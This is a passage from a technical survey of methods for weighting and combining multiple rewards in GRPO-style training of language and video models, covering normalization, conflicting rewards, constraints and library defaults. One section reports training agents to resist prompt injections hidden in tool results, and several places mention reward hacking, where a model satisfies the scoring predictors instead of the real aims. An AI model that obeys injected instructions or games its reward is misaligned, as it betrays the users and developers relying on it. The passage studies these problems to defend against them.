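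The measure of separation, known as Hoyer sparsity, fits GRPO poorly. Scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 give S = 0.11, while 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9 give S = 0.008, yet both groups produce the same advantages once GRPO subtracts each group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The weights may also change very little. For two rewards with means of 0.8 and 0.6, S values of 0.01 and 0.11, thresholds of 0.75 and β = 0.3, an ordinary sigmoid gives weights of 0.497 and 0.503. The method therefore needs a much steeper function to change the balance noticeably.

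The reported gains are modest. On VBench, which tests video quality and how well videos match their prompts, the 1.3-billion-parameter version of the video generator Wan2.1 scored 79.58 before training, 79.72 after training with fixed weights, and 80.56 after training with the changing weights. The 14-billion-parameter version went from 81.46 to 82.09 with the changing weights, but there was no fixed-weight run for comparison.

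A smaller test with three rewards shows more directly that changing the weights may prevent one score from falling while others rise. With fixed weights, motion and text match improved, but visual quality fell from 3.448 to 3.412. With changing weights, all three improved, and visual quality reached 3.501. Li and colleagues also asked 65 people to compare videos. Participants preferred the trained model's visual quality in 52% of cases and the untrained model's in 17%, but this comparison cannot separate the effect of the weights from that of training in general. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces reward hacking without eliminating it.

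He and colleagues use a simpler statistic, the coefficient of variation, which is a reward's standard deviation over the batch divided by its mean. Each reward's weight is its coefficient divided by the sum of all the rewards' coefficients. If a fraction p of outputs earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the coefficient is √((1 − p)/p). When 10% of answers are correct and 90% are short enough, the coefficients are 3 for correctness and 0.33 for length, so correctness gets a weight of 0.9 and length a weight of 0.1.

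The method multiplies the rewards in GRPO and the normalized advantages in GDPO. The table gives accuracy on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard in percent, and summary quality as scored out of 20 by a language model.

| Task | GRPO | GRPO, changing weights | GDPO | GDPO, changing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 1.5 billion parameters | 32.55 | 33.53 | 33.82 | 34.02 |
| Tool calling, 3 billion parameters | 36.27 | 36.35 | 35.58 | 36.62 |
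| Summaries, 1.5 billion parameters | 18.20 | 18.80 | 18.80 | 19.07 |

All six differences favor the changing weights, but those for tool calling are small. The leaderboard has about 3,300 test cases, so the sampling error on each accuracy is about 0.8 points. The method added less than 3% to training time. He and colleagues tested it with only two rewards. They also note that adding a constant to a reward, which is necessary if the reward can be negative, changes the coefficient.

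*DVAO* (2026) also proposes combining the advantages from several rewards with weights that adapt to variance.

In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use gradients to set the weights instead. At each step, their main method computes a separate gradient for each reward and raises the weight of rewards whose gradients are large and point in the same direction as the others. They trained Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems correctly, briefly and clearly. The model learned brevity quickly, so the weight on brevity soon fell from a third to about a fifth, and most of the difference went to accuracy.

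With GRPO, this model reached 83.6% accuracy with an average of 650 tokens. Three runs with different fixed weights reached 83.0–83.6% with 831–861 tokens. However, in another of the paper's experiments, a fixed-weight run with a constant learning rate reached 83.7% with 650 tokens. Training settings may therefore matter as much as changing the weights. Computing separate gradients also slows training. When He and colleagues ran a version of this method, each training step took 159–189% longer, and the results were about the same as with their own method.

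Lu and colleagues' second method is for developers who already have weights in mind. It keeps those weights and multiplies every output's total reward by a common factor between 0.5 and 2, which is higher if the latest update produced a new best trade-off on validation data. GRPO's division cancels any factor that all outputs in a group share, so the method should have no effect with standard GRPO. But the paper reports differences for GRPO, including an accuracy gain from 83.2% to 85.0% in one setting. If those runs used the standard formula, the differences show how much results vary by chance.

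If a developer applies a changing weight before the division, the weight cancels in any group where only one reward varies, just as a fixed weight does. This affects the video method and the GRPO version of He and colleagues' method, but not the GDPO version.

### When to set the weights by hand

Statistics such as spread and gradient size indicate what the model can still learn, but not what the developer values. If correctness matters ten times as much as style, the developer has to supply that ratio. He and colleagues allow for this by multiplying their changing weights by fixed ones. The video method also relies on the developer to order the rewards, with visual quality first.

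Hand-set weights are safer when a reward is noisy or when failures are rare but serious. A judge that scores at random keeps producing spread however long training lasts, so a method that weights rewards by their spread may give it weight as if the model still had a skill to learn. If 99% of outputs pass a safety check, the coefficient of variation of its scores is only 0.1, so He and colleagues' method would give the check little weight.

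Fixed weights also make a run easier to interpret, because the total reward measures the same quantity at step 400 as at step 100. If the weights change during training, the total can rise just because weight has moved to a reward that was already high, so the developer has to track each reward separately.

Changing the weights during training helps most when the rewards are compatible and the model learns them at different speeds. Lu and colleagues report limited gains with Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, whose shorter responses were consistently less accurate. With such models, the developer has to decide how much accuracy to give up for shorter responses, or set a firm limit on length.

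## Handling rewards that conflict

Two rewards conflict within a group when the outputs that do well on one do badly on the other. Their sum is then nearly the same for every output, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies whatever differences remain. A developer can normalize differently, or replace the weighted sum with a rule that limits how much one reward may be reduced to improve another.

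### When opposed rewards cancel

Suppose four outputs score 1, 0, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 1, 0 and 1.1 on another. The totals are 1, 1, 1 and 1.1, with a standard deviation of 0.043. GRPO gives the fourth output an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58, although its total is only 0.1 higher.

If both rewards have standard deviation σ and their correlation is ρ, the standard deviation of their sum is

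σ × √(2(1 + ρ)).

If two rewards each have a standard deviation of σ within a group, their sum has a standard deviation of 1.41σ when they are uncorrelated and 0.14σ when their correlation is −0.99. The advantage is the sum's distance from the group mean divided by this standard deviation, so an output whose total is 0.1σ above the mean gets an advantage of 0.07 in the first case and 0.71 in the second.

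Adding two conflicting rewards cancels much of their variation but not their random errors. If each reward in the example has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, the total has noise of about 0.028. That is small compared with the spread of either reward, about 0.5, but it is two thirds of the spread of the total.

A large advantage is sometimes right in such a group. For example, an agent might have to complete a task and resist an attack, with a reward of 1 for each. Four outputs earn 1, 0, 0 and 1 for the task and 0, 1, 1 and 1 for security. The totals are 1, 1, 1 and 2, and GRPO again gives the fourth output an advantage of 1.73. This time the large advantage is justified, because the fourth output both completes the task and resists the attack. The table compares the fourth output's advantage in the two groups, and includes CorrGRPO, which divides by a function of the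 correlations between rewards.

| Method | Fourth output leads by 0.1 on one reward | Fourth output achieves both aims |
|---|---|---|
| Sum-then-normalize | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Sum without the standard deviation | 0.075 | 0.75 |
| Normalize-then-sum | 0.09 | 1.58 |
| CorrGRPO | 1.12 | 0.82 |

Leaving out the division, or normalizing each reward separately, keeps the trivial lead small and the real achievement large.

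When two rewards of equal weight are exactly opposed, as in Liu and colleagues' example of (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), their separately normalized values cancel and every advantage is zero. Weights of 1 and 0.5 would leave half of the first reward's signal, giving advantages of 0.35, 0.35 and −0.71. The advantages follow the reward with the larger weight, and their size depends on the difference between the weights.

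GDPO's batch step can enlarge the small advantages that conflicting rewards produce. If the rewards in every group of a batch conflicted as much as in the first example, the step would turn normalize-then-sum advantages of −0.10 and 0.09 into −1.45 and 1.38. This doesn't happen if the rewards agree in most of the batch's groups.

### CorrGRPO

CorrGRPO computes

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / √(sum of ρₗₘ over all l and m),

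where R is the weighted total and ρₗₘ the correlation between rewards l and m within the group. For two rewards the divisor is √(2(1 + ρ)). Hu and colleagues want the advantages to be smaller when rewards duplicate each other and larger when they pull apart. GRPO's divisor already has this property, but it also depends on scale. In their example with three rewards, one has a variance of 14.17 and accounts for 91% of the variance of the total, so the close correlation between the other two hardly affects the divisor.

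Using correlations removes that scale effect, but it does not stop the divisor from shrinking. If all rewards have the same standard deviation σ, GRPO's divisor is σ times CorrGRPO's, so CorrGRPO's advantages are σ times GRPO's, whatever the correlation. Groups with widely spread rewards therefore get more weight, as they do under Dr. GRPO. CorrGRPO still magnifies a small remainder in a group whose rewards conflict, so it gives the trivial lead in the table a larger advantage than the output that achieves both aims.

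The most relevant experiment trained agents to complete tasks while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the results of their tools. An agent can avoid the attack by not using the tools, but then it fails the task. The rewards for completing the task and for resisting the attack were each 0 or 1 and had equal weight. The table gives percentages on held-out cases from AgentDojo, the benchmark that also supplied the training tasks.

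| Model | Training | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 28.6 | 14.6 | 3.9 |
| | GRPO | 52.4 | 66.9 | 0.0 |
| | CorrGRPO | 95.2 | 84.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 38.1 | 30.5 | 11.3 |
| | GRPO | 90.5 | 80.0 | 0.3 |
| | CorrGRPO | 85.7 | 83.1 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 71.4 | 32.3 | 19.5 |
| | GRPO | 85.7 | 77.2 | 2.1 |
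| | CorrGRPO | 85.7 | 75.1 | 1.5 |

CorrGRPO clearly did better with the smallest model. With the other two, the differences under attack are two or three points, which could be chance with 390 attacked cases. The column without attacks covers only 21 cases, and the 7-billion-parameter models differ there by a single task.

The same agents then ran on a different benchmark, Agent Security Bench, without further training. When not under attack, Qwen2.5-7B completed 64.8% of tasks before training, 30.0% after GRPO and 59.8% after CorrGRPO. GRPO apparently made this model less useful on unfamiliar tasks, and CorrGRPO avoided most of that loss. The comparison includes neither GDPO nor Dr. GRPO, so it cannot show whether the correlations matter or whether dropping the standard deviation would have worked as well.

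The evidence from tool calling is weaker. CorrGRPO got more calls fully correct than GRPO with all three models, but on a held-out set of 80 examples it led by one to three examples. On API-Bank, a separate benchmark, it led by 1.1 to 3.9 points.

Hu and colleagues also combined CorrGRPO with other methods on the coding task. The average share of problems solved rose from 50.3% to 51.6% with CISPO and from 50.7% to 50.9% with DAPO, but fell from 48.9% to 48.2% with GDPO. They acknowledge that adding CorrGRPO to GDPO need not improve on GDPO alone. This is because CorrGRPO replaces only the last divisor in GDPO, which is a single number for the whole batch, so the change works like a different learning rate.

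Another approach is to make the rewards uncorrelated before adding them. According to Hu and colleagues, a 2026 method called RDPO does this with a linear transformation called Mahalanobis whitening. For two normalized rewards, whitening multiplies their sum by 1/√(1 + ρ), where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.95 the factor is 0.72, which sensibly discounts rewards that nearly duplicate each other. At −0.99 the rewards nearly cancel and the factor is 10, so without some cap whitening magnifies the small remainder, as GRPO's division does.

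### Opposite errors in one response

A response can also contain errors that call for opposite corrections. *MemCalib* tests how language models use stored facts about a user, with an average of about 16 facts per query. Depending on the query, a fact should have no effect on the response, a limited effect or a decisive one. A model may use an irrelevant fact in one sentence and overlook a decisive one in the next.

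The researchers gave separate rewards for the nine combinations of intended and actual effect. They trained three models on 8,000 queries, with eight responses per query. Each cell in the table shows the severity of over-use and then of under-use, each from 0 to 100, where lower is better.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-3-8B | Qwen3.5-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.0 / 33.4 | 14.8 / 21.8 | 15.4 / 15.8 |
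| GRPO | 23.9 / 11.3 | 18.4 / 5.7 | 17.4 / 5.6 |
| GDPO | 16.0 / 14.3 | 17.3 / 7.1 | 15.7 / 6.0 |
| MemCalib-RL | 15.0 / 6.8 | 9.3 / 13.2 | 13.0 / 6.9 |

GRPO reduced under-use but increased over-use in all three models. GDPO reduced both errors in Qwen3-8B, where it scored 72.3 overall to GRPO's 67.6. It led GRPO overall by 1.1 points with the largest model and trailed it by 0.2 points with Ministral.

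Much of the apparent conflict under GRPO probably comes from differences in the scale of the rewards. The researchers divide each reward by the number of facts with the same intended effect. A typical query has 13 facts to ignore and one that should be decisive. Giving one of the 13 a limited effect lowers the total reward by 2/13, or 0.15, while ignoring the decisive fact lowers it by 3. A model trained on the sum therefore learns mainly to avoid overlooking facts. Normalizing each reward separately, as GDPO does, reduces this imbalance, which fits the lower over-use under GDPO in all three models.

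GDPO still gives every token of a response the same advantage. MemCalib-RL, the researchers' own method, keeps the separate normalization but redistributes each reward's advantage over the tokens. It removes the relevant facts from the prompt, measures how the probability of each token in the finished response changes, and shifts the advantage toward the tokens the facts influenced. This takes up to eight extra passes through the model for each response. MemCalib-RL lowered both errors in all three models and had the best overall scores. With Ministral, though, it left more than twice as much under-use as GRPO did, so its better overall score there came with a different balance between the two errors.

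The same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged the responses in training and in the final test. A human annotator agreed with it on 145 of 150 randomly chosen judgments, and a second judge model ranked the training methods for Qwen3-8B in almost the same order.

### The Pareto front

Even with perfectly scaled rewards, a weighted sum cannot select every reasonable compromise. An option is on the Pareto front if no other option is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. Suppose a model can produce four outputs, with these values on two rewards:

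- A earns 0.9 and 0.1.
- B earns 0.4 and 0.4.
- C earns 0.1 and 0.9.
- D earns 0.3 and 0.3.

B beats D on both rewards, so D is not on the front. A, B and C are on the front because moving from any one of them to another lowers one of the rewards.

With weights w and 1 − w, the weighted sum is 0.1 + 0.8w for A, 0.9 − 0.8w for C and always 0.4 for B. The sums for A and C add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more, and B never has the highest sum. B lies below the straight line from A to C, where the front bends inward, in what is often called its concave part. If B scored 0.6 on each reward, it would lie above the line and have the highest sum for any w between 0.375 and 0.625.

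*C-MORAL* (Gao, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument against weighted sums in drug design. The paper asserts that the fronts between molecular properties typically bend inward, but the argument does not depend on how common such fronts are.

The argument has an exception for generative models, because they choose their outputs at random. A model that produces A half the time and C half the time averages 0.5 on each reward, which is better than B on both. If only the averages matter, the weighted sum is sufficient. B is useful when each output must be acceptable by itself, as in drug design, where a toxic molecule that works and a harmless one that doesn't are both unusable.

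Researchers often measure a whole front by its hypervolume, which for two rewards is the area of all points that at least one option matches or beats on both rewards. Measured from zero, A and C together cover 0.17, and adding B raises this to 0.26. B therefore increases the hypervolume, even though no weighting of the two rewards would give it the highest sum.

Hu and colleagues report such a front for correctness and speed in their coding experiments, and every point on it comes from a CorrGRPO model. Speed is the share of correct programs that run faster than a reference program. Their results give areas of 0.140 for CorrGRPO, 0.086 for GRPO and 0.080 for GDPO, with four model sizes for each method. The comparison is less decisive than these areas suggest. The fastest point, at 67.9%, comes from the smallest model, which solved only nine of 228 problems, so that percentage is based on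 at most nine programs. The front also combines models of different sizes, so it does not show how a single model could trade correctness for speed.

Hypervolume can steer training too, as in Lu and colleagues' second method from the previous section, although standard GRPO cancels its effect.

### Rules that ask for every aim at once

The simplest rule that favors balanced outputs is to use the lowest of an output's rewards. The geometric mean, which for two rewards is the square root of their product, penalizes imbalance less. The next table applies both rules to four new outputs and also shows the GRPO advantages computed from the sum and the minimum.

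| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Safety | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Sum | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Minimum | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Geometric mean | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Advantage from the sum | 1.07 | 0.53 | 0 | −1.60 |
| Advantage from the minimum | −0.23 | 1.61 | −1.15 | −0.23 |

The sum favors output 1, which is very helpful but not very safe. The minimum favors output 2 and discourages output 1.

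The minimum and the geometric mean would also both rank B first in the Pareto example, but they differ when the balanced option is weak. If D were not available and B earned only 0.2 on each reward, B would still be on the front and would still have the highest minimum. The geometric mean would be 0.2 for B and 0.3 for the two extremes, A and C, so it would rank both of them above B.

The minimum wastes information, because it ranks an output with 0.31 on both rewards above one with 0.30 and 1.00. It also gives no signal when all outputs fail equally on one reward, however much they differ on the rest. A soft minimum reduces these problems:

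−(1/k) × log(sum over m of e^(−k × rₘ)).

A large k makes this close to the true minimum, while a small k lets the other rewards count as well.

Gao, Jeon and colleagues tested such rules on language models that modify molecules. Each task specified three to five properties, such as drug-likeness or toxicity to the heart, and the model had to improve the deficient ones by a set margin while keeping the others within a margin. The researchers used the geometric mean with GRPO. With GDPO they applied a soft minimum to the normalized advantages, because these can be negative and the geometric mean requires positive numbers. The table shows the percentage of successful molecules for a Mistral model on five tasks. The starting model succeeded 33.7% of the time.

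| How the rewards were combined | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 24.2 | 9.5 |
| Geometric mean (GRPO) or soft minimum (GDPO) | 39.7 | 37.3 |
| The same, with property scores rescaled to 0–1 | 48.9 | 47.0 |

Training on the ordinary average left the model worse than it was before training. The average similarity to the original molecules also fell, from 0.58 to 0.35 with GRPO and 0.28 with GDPO. With the other rules, the similarity was 0.57 or more.

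No run combined rescaled scores with an ordinary average. One property needed a change of 1.0 where the others needed 0.1 or 0.2, so it may have dominated the plain GRPO average. But GDPO removes such differences in scale, and its average did even worse, which suggests that the rule for combining rewards itself matters. The success rates also depend on software predictions of the properties, and the researchers used the same predictors in training and testing, so the model may partly have learned to satisfy the predictors.

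With two normalized rewards and k = 1, this GDPO formula assigns an advantage of −log 2, or about −0.69, to an output that is exactly average on both. The group's mean advantage can never be higher than that. A developer who copies the formula should subtract the group mean again, this time from the combined advantages. Otherwise training lowers the probability of many above-average outputs, which adds noise.

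For reward models trained on comparisons, *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) proposes transforming each score before adding:

log σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the score of a reference output for the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that a judge prefers the output to the reference. Adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities, so the sum is the logarithm of the chance that the output wins on every aim, if the judgments are independent. This is why the sum acts like a logical "and".

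Output A might score 4 above the reference on helpfulness and 2 below it on safety, while output B scores 1 above on helpfulness and 0.5 above on safety. Adding the differences gives 2 for A and 1.5 for B, so A ranks higher. Applying a sigmoid to each difference gives probabilities of 0.98 and 0.12 for A, with a product of 0.12, and 0.73 and 0.62 for B, with a product of 0.45. The transformed sum is the log of this product, so it ranks B higher. It rises by only 0.01 when a lead grows from 4 to 5, but by 0.81 when a deficit shrinks from 2 to 1.

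In that paper's experiments, the transformed sum outperformed the plain sum in reinforcement learning and in best-of-k selection, where a developer samples k outputs and keeps the best. It did better even when the trained model stayed close to its starting point. There was little reward hacking to prevent in those cases, so the researchers attribute the improvement mainly to the "and" effect. They did not test the transform with GRPO.

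All these rules need rewards with a common scale and a meaningful zero. Adding 1 to every safety score doesn't change GRPO's advantages when a developer sums the rewards, but it can change which reward is the minimum. The log-sigmoid method takes its zero from the reference output. The developer also has to apply the rule before subtracting the group mean, except in designs like the GDPO version above.

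### A limit instead of a weight

Sometimes the developer knows what level of one reward is acceptable but not how much of the other it is worth. A limit is then more natural than a weight. The goal is to maximize the average reward R while keeping an average cost C, such as the share of unsafe responses, at or below a limit d.

The Lagrangian method turns this into a sequence of ordinary training steps. The model is trained on R − λ(C − d), where λ is a multiplier that cannot be negative, and after each step the developer updates the multiplier:

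λ ← max(0, λ + η × (C − d)).

Suppose the limit is 5%, λ is 1 and the step size η is 2. If 12% of responses are unsafe, λ rises to 1.14 and the penalty for unsafe responses increases. If the unsafe share later falls to 3%, λ drops by 0.04, which shifts weight back toward the reward.

Hu and colleagues trace this approach in language models to Safe RLHF (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), which maximizes helpfulness under safety constraints. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the approach to GRPO. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) considers group-normalized advantages and constraints together for control tasks.

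A multiplier can grow very large if the model takes a long time to learn how to meet the limit. This makes the updates very large and training unstable. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) prevents this by making the weights of the reward and all the costs add up to 1. If there is one cost and it counts 20 times as much as the reward, the cost gets a weight of about 0.95 and the reward about 0.05. This keeps the update bounded while still letting the constraint dominate.

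GRPO's normalization changes how the multiplier works, and the effect depends on the order of operations.

If the developer adds the reward and the weighted cost before normalizing, the cost's weight relative to the reward stays at λ within a group. Normalizing cancels any common factor, so rescaling the weights to add up to 1 changes nothing. But in a group where only the cost varies, normalizing also cancels λ, so a λ of 0.01 has the same effect as a λ of 10.

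If the developer normalizes first, the effective multiplier in a group is

λ × σ_R / σ_C,

where σ_R and σ_C are the standard deviations of the reward and the cost. Suppose four outputs earn rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and only the first is unsafe, with a cost of 1. With λ = 0.3, the totals are 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and summing first gives the second output the highest advantage. The standard deviations are 0.22 and 0.43, so normalizing first lowers the effective multiplier to 0.15. The unsafe output then gets the highest advantage, at 0.82 against 0.62 for the second. In larger groups the distortion goes the other way once unsafe outputs are rare, because σ_C shrinks. It is 0.5 when half of 16 outputs are unsafe and 0.24 when one is.

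The updates to λ partly correct for this. The multiplier keeps rising while too many responses are unsafe, so the model may still end up within the limit. But the penalty for an unsafe response differs from prompt to prompt, so the model may give up more reward than necessary. Dr. GRPO keeps the penalty at λ for every prompt and makes the bounded weights useful again.

Subtracting the group mean also removes the limit d from the advantages, since d is the same for every output. The limit therefore affects training only through the update of λ. That update has to use the raw costs, because normalized costs average zero in every group, whether or not the limit is violated.

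A model can meet a limit on an average and still fail often on some prompts. For example, it meets a 5% limit on unsafe responses if half its responses to a tenth of the prompts are unsafe and all its others are safe. If every response has to comply, the developer also needs a filter on the outputs, or at least a conditional reward.

### Conflicting aims or a faulty reward model

Two rewards can be negatively correlated even when the aims behind them are compatible, because the model may not yet have learned to achieve both. The smallest agent in the CorrGRPO experiments completed 15% of its tasks under attack before training and 84% afterwards, while successful attacks became rarer. Utility and security were compatible in that case, even if few early attempts achieved both.

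Rewards may also conflict because one of the reward models is wrong. In the MO-GRPO experiments, readability seemed to conflict with accuracy because the readability measure gave a high score to English text in a Japanese translation task. No choice of weights can make such a measure reward what the developer wants. Hu and colleagues state that their normalization does not correct biased or misspecified rewards either.

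The most direct way to check whether two conflicting rewards reflect a real trade-off is to collect outputs that score high on one and low on the other, and have people judge them on both aims. If people agree with both scores, the trade-off is real and the developer has to decide how to balance the aims. If they disagree with one score, that reward model needs fixing.

This check matters most before using the stricter rules. If a safety model wrongly gives 0 to a harmless answer, a weighted sum loses only its safety term, but a minimum drops to 0 however good the answer is. With a Lagrangian limit, false alarms that the policy cannot avoid keep the measured cost above d, so λ keeps rising and the other reward has less and less influence.

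An ensemble, a set of several reward models for the same aim, can reduce some of these errors. If each of K models has an error with variance v, and the errors of any two have correlation c, the average of their scores has an error variance of

v × (c + (1 − c)/K).

If each model's error has variance v, averaging five models with independent errors reduces the variance to 0.2v. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.6v, and adding more models can't bring it below 0.5v. Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share many errors because they learn the same judges' habits.

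Taking the lowest score in the ensemble guards against outputs that only some of the models overrate. Suppose three models give a fluent mistranslation 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, and each gives an accurate translation 0.7. The mistranslation has the higher average, 0.73 to 0.70, but the accurate translation has the higher minimum, 0.7 to 0.4. If all three models gave the mistranslation 0.9, neither method would help. Taking the minimum also penalizes a good but unusual output that one model happens to score too low.

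An ensemble cannot resolve a real conflict between aims, because averaging the scores of a helpfulness model and a safety model is a weighted sum with equal weights. A developer who uses ensembles should combine the models for each aim before combining the aims. Adding the scores of five safety models and one helpfulness model directly would give safety five times the intended weight. Keeping the aims separate also makes differences between scores easier to interpret. If the safety models score an output differently, at least one of them is wrong, and that output is a good candidate for human review.

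## Configuring and checking a training run

Training software turns most of the choices described so far into a few settings. If a developer doesn't change them, the defaults determine the weights, the scale and the order of aggregation. The run usually continues without an error even if the defaults don't suit the rewards.

### TRL and its defaults

TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models after pretraining, accepts a list of reward functions, each of which can be a small program or a reward model. The defaults below come from Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, as documented when version 1.6.0 was the latest stable release.

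| Setting | Default | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| `reward_weights` | 1.0 for each reward | One raw unit of any reward counts as much as one unit of any other |
| `multi_objective_aggregation` | `"sum_then_normalize"` | The reward that varies most within groups dominates |
| `scale_rewards` | `"group"` | A small weight cancels in groups where only that reward varies |
| `num_generations` | 8 | If the model succeeds 10% of the time, 43% of groups contain no success |
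| `beta` | 0.0 | Nothing penalizes drift from the reference model |
| `max_completion_length` | 256 tokens | Generation stops there, finished or not |
| `loss_type` | `"dapo"` | Every token counts equally, so long outputs have more influence |

The length limit can unintentionally reward short answers. If a reasoning model needs 1,000 tokens to reach its final answer and the limit is 256, its output is cut off and a correctness check scores it 0. TRL logs the share of truncated outputs, so the problem is easy to spot.

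Setting `scale_rewards` to `"none"` gives Dr. GRPO's advantages. The third option, `"batch"`, still subtracts each group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the rewards over the whole batch. In the earlier group of four wrong answers with a style weight of 0.1, a batch standard deviation of 0.5 would make the largest advantage 0.04 instead of 1.41. The small weight would therefore still keep the style reward's effect small.

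The `"normalize_then_sum"` option applies GDPO, including its batch step. A developer who prefers fixed scales can keep the default order and divide each reward's weight by its scale instead. In the earlier example that mixed win rates with text-match scores, dividing the text-match scores by 3.79 is the same as giving them a weight of 0.26.

TRL has no setting for conditional rewards. Each reward function receives the prompts and outputs but not the other functions' results, so a length reward that depends on correctness has to check correctness itself. The functions also receive the state of the training run, which lets a developer raise a threshold as training progresses.

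Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* includes an example modeled on DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with rule-based rewards. The example samples 16 outputs per prompt, sets `beta` to 0.001, and uses one reward for accuracy and one for format. With equal weights and rewards of 0 or 1, a wrong answer in the right format gets the same total reward as a correct answer in the wrong format. This tie matters less once every output has the right format.

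### Missing rewards

A TRL reward function can return `None` for prompts it doesn't apply to, and the trainer then leaves that reward out of the sum. This is useful when a run mixes mathematics and code, but it has the same effect on the sum as returning zero.

That is harmless if the reward is missing for the whole group. But if a judge times out on one output, that output is treated as if it had scored 0. Scores of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and a missing value give advantages of 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73, so training discourages the fourth output because of a network fault. The GDPO code that Liu and colleagues published for TRL also replaces missing values with 0 before normalizing. It is safer to retry the call and, if that fails, discard the whole group.

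A mismatched label is enough to leave prompts without a reward, as an example in TRL's documentation shows. The dataset labels programming prompts "code", but the reward function for programming checks for the label "coding". As printed, neither reward function in the example scores the programming prompts, so the model learns only from the mathematics prompts.

### verl and NeMo RL

In verl, another open-source library, ordinary GRPO receives one number per output, so any weights or conditions belong in the developer's own scoring function. The verl source code divides by the group's standard deviation unless the developer sets `norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo` to false. To reproduce Dr. GRPO in full, the developer must also change how the loss averages over tokens and turn off the penalty for drift, according to verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*.

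verl's version of GDPO requires a list of reward names, `gdpo_reward_keys`, and gives each reward a weight of 1 by default. It computes the advantages from the listed rewards and ignores the total. If a developer has written a penalty into the total but not into a listed reward, switching from GRPO to GDPO removes the penalty.

The standard-deviation flag also affects GDPO. With the flag off, verl subtracts each reward's group mean, adds the weighted results and rescales the sum over the batch. This is an ordinary weighted sum with one divisor for the whole batch, even though the configuration is still set to "gdpo".

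The batch step also differs between implementations. Liu and colleagues' TRL code averages over outputs, so the batch mean is zero. verl averages over tokens, so long outputs count more. Suppose a batch contains a correct answer of 100 tokens with an advantage of 1 and a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens with an advantage of −1. The mean over tokens is −0.82 and the standard deviation is 0.57. The batch step changes the correct answer's advantage to 3.16 and the wrong answer's to −0.32. In a larger batch with the same mean, an advantage of −0.5 would become positive.

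Both libraries add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. The constant is 0.0001 in Liu and colleagues' TRL code and 0.000001 in verl. If rounding differences give a group's scores a standard deviation of 0.00001, the TRL code shrinks the advantages to 9% of their full size, while verl shrinks them to 91%. Rounding scores before training removes this difference.

NVIDIA's NeMo RL library, which the company used to post-train its Nemotron-3-Super model, added GDPO in version 0.6. The configuration on NVIDIA's *Releases* page enables GDPO by setting the advantage estimator's name to `"gdpo"`, turning reward normalization on and turning the leave-one-out baseline off.

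The library also has an explicit setting for how the loss is averaged. NVIDIA's *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL* works through a batch with one response of 10 tokens and one of 1,000. The long response accounts for about 99% of the update if every token counts equally, and half if every response counts equally. A developer using a length reward should keep this setting fixed while tuning the reward, since both affect how strongly training responds to long outputs.

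### Flow-Factory's two reward interfaces

Flow-Factory, the framework for image and video generators, is the only one of these libraries with separate interfaces for pointwise and groupwise rewards. Ping and colleagues treat pairwise comparison as a special case of the groupwise interface. One built-in groupwise reward, `PickScore_Rank`, ranks images by their PickScore, which is computed for each image separately. A groupwise reward therefore uses the whole group, but doesn't necessarily come from a judge that compares the images side by side.

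The framework loads each reward model once, however many rewards use it. If three rewards use the same judge with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes per parameter, loading it once instead of three times saves 28 GB of memory. The three rewards may share the judge's errors, so they are not independent measurements.

Flow-Factory can combine rewards by a weighted sum or by GDPO-style normalization of each reward, and Ping and colleagues let users add other rules in the trainer's `compute_advantages` method. One built-in judge for image editing scores four aspects of a picture and merges them into a single score between 0 and 1 before the rewards are combined, so the weights in the configuration can't change the balance among those aspects.

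### Keeping each group together

A groupwise reward model needs all the outputs for a prompt at once, but distributed training doesn't always keep them on the same machine.

TRL requires the total batch size to be divisible by the group size, but each process's share of the batch can be smaller than a group. In Liu and colleagues' TRL code, the reward functions run before the trainer gathers the rewards from all processes and normalizes them. A reward function that compares responses within a group may therefore compare only part of the group.

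Suppose two processes split a group of eight outputs, with the four best on one and the four worst on the other. Each process compares only its own four outputs and returns win rates of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The trainer then normalizes all eight rewards together, which gives the fourth-best output an advantage of −1.34 and the fifth-best an advantage of 1.34. This raises no error because every output has a reward.

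A developer can avoid this by giving each process whole groups, or by gathering the outputs before judging them. A judge on a separate server can also hold the outputs for a prompt until all of them arrive, but it needs a time limit so that one failed generation doesn't block the group. To check the setup, the developer can log how many outputs the judge receives for each prompt and stop the run if the number ever differs from G.

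Waiting for the group also adds time. If the outputs finish between 20 and 60 seconds after the start, a pointwise judge can score most of them while the rest are still being generated, whereas a joint ranking cannot begin until the last output is done. Pairwise comparison can start early but has more left to do at the end, since 7 of the 28 pairs in a group of eight involve the last output.

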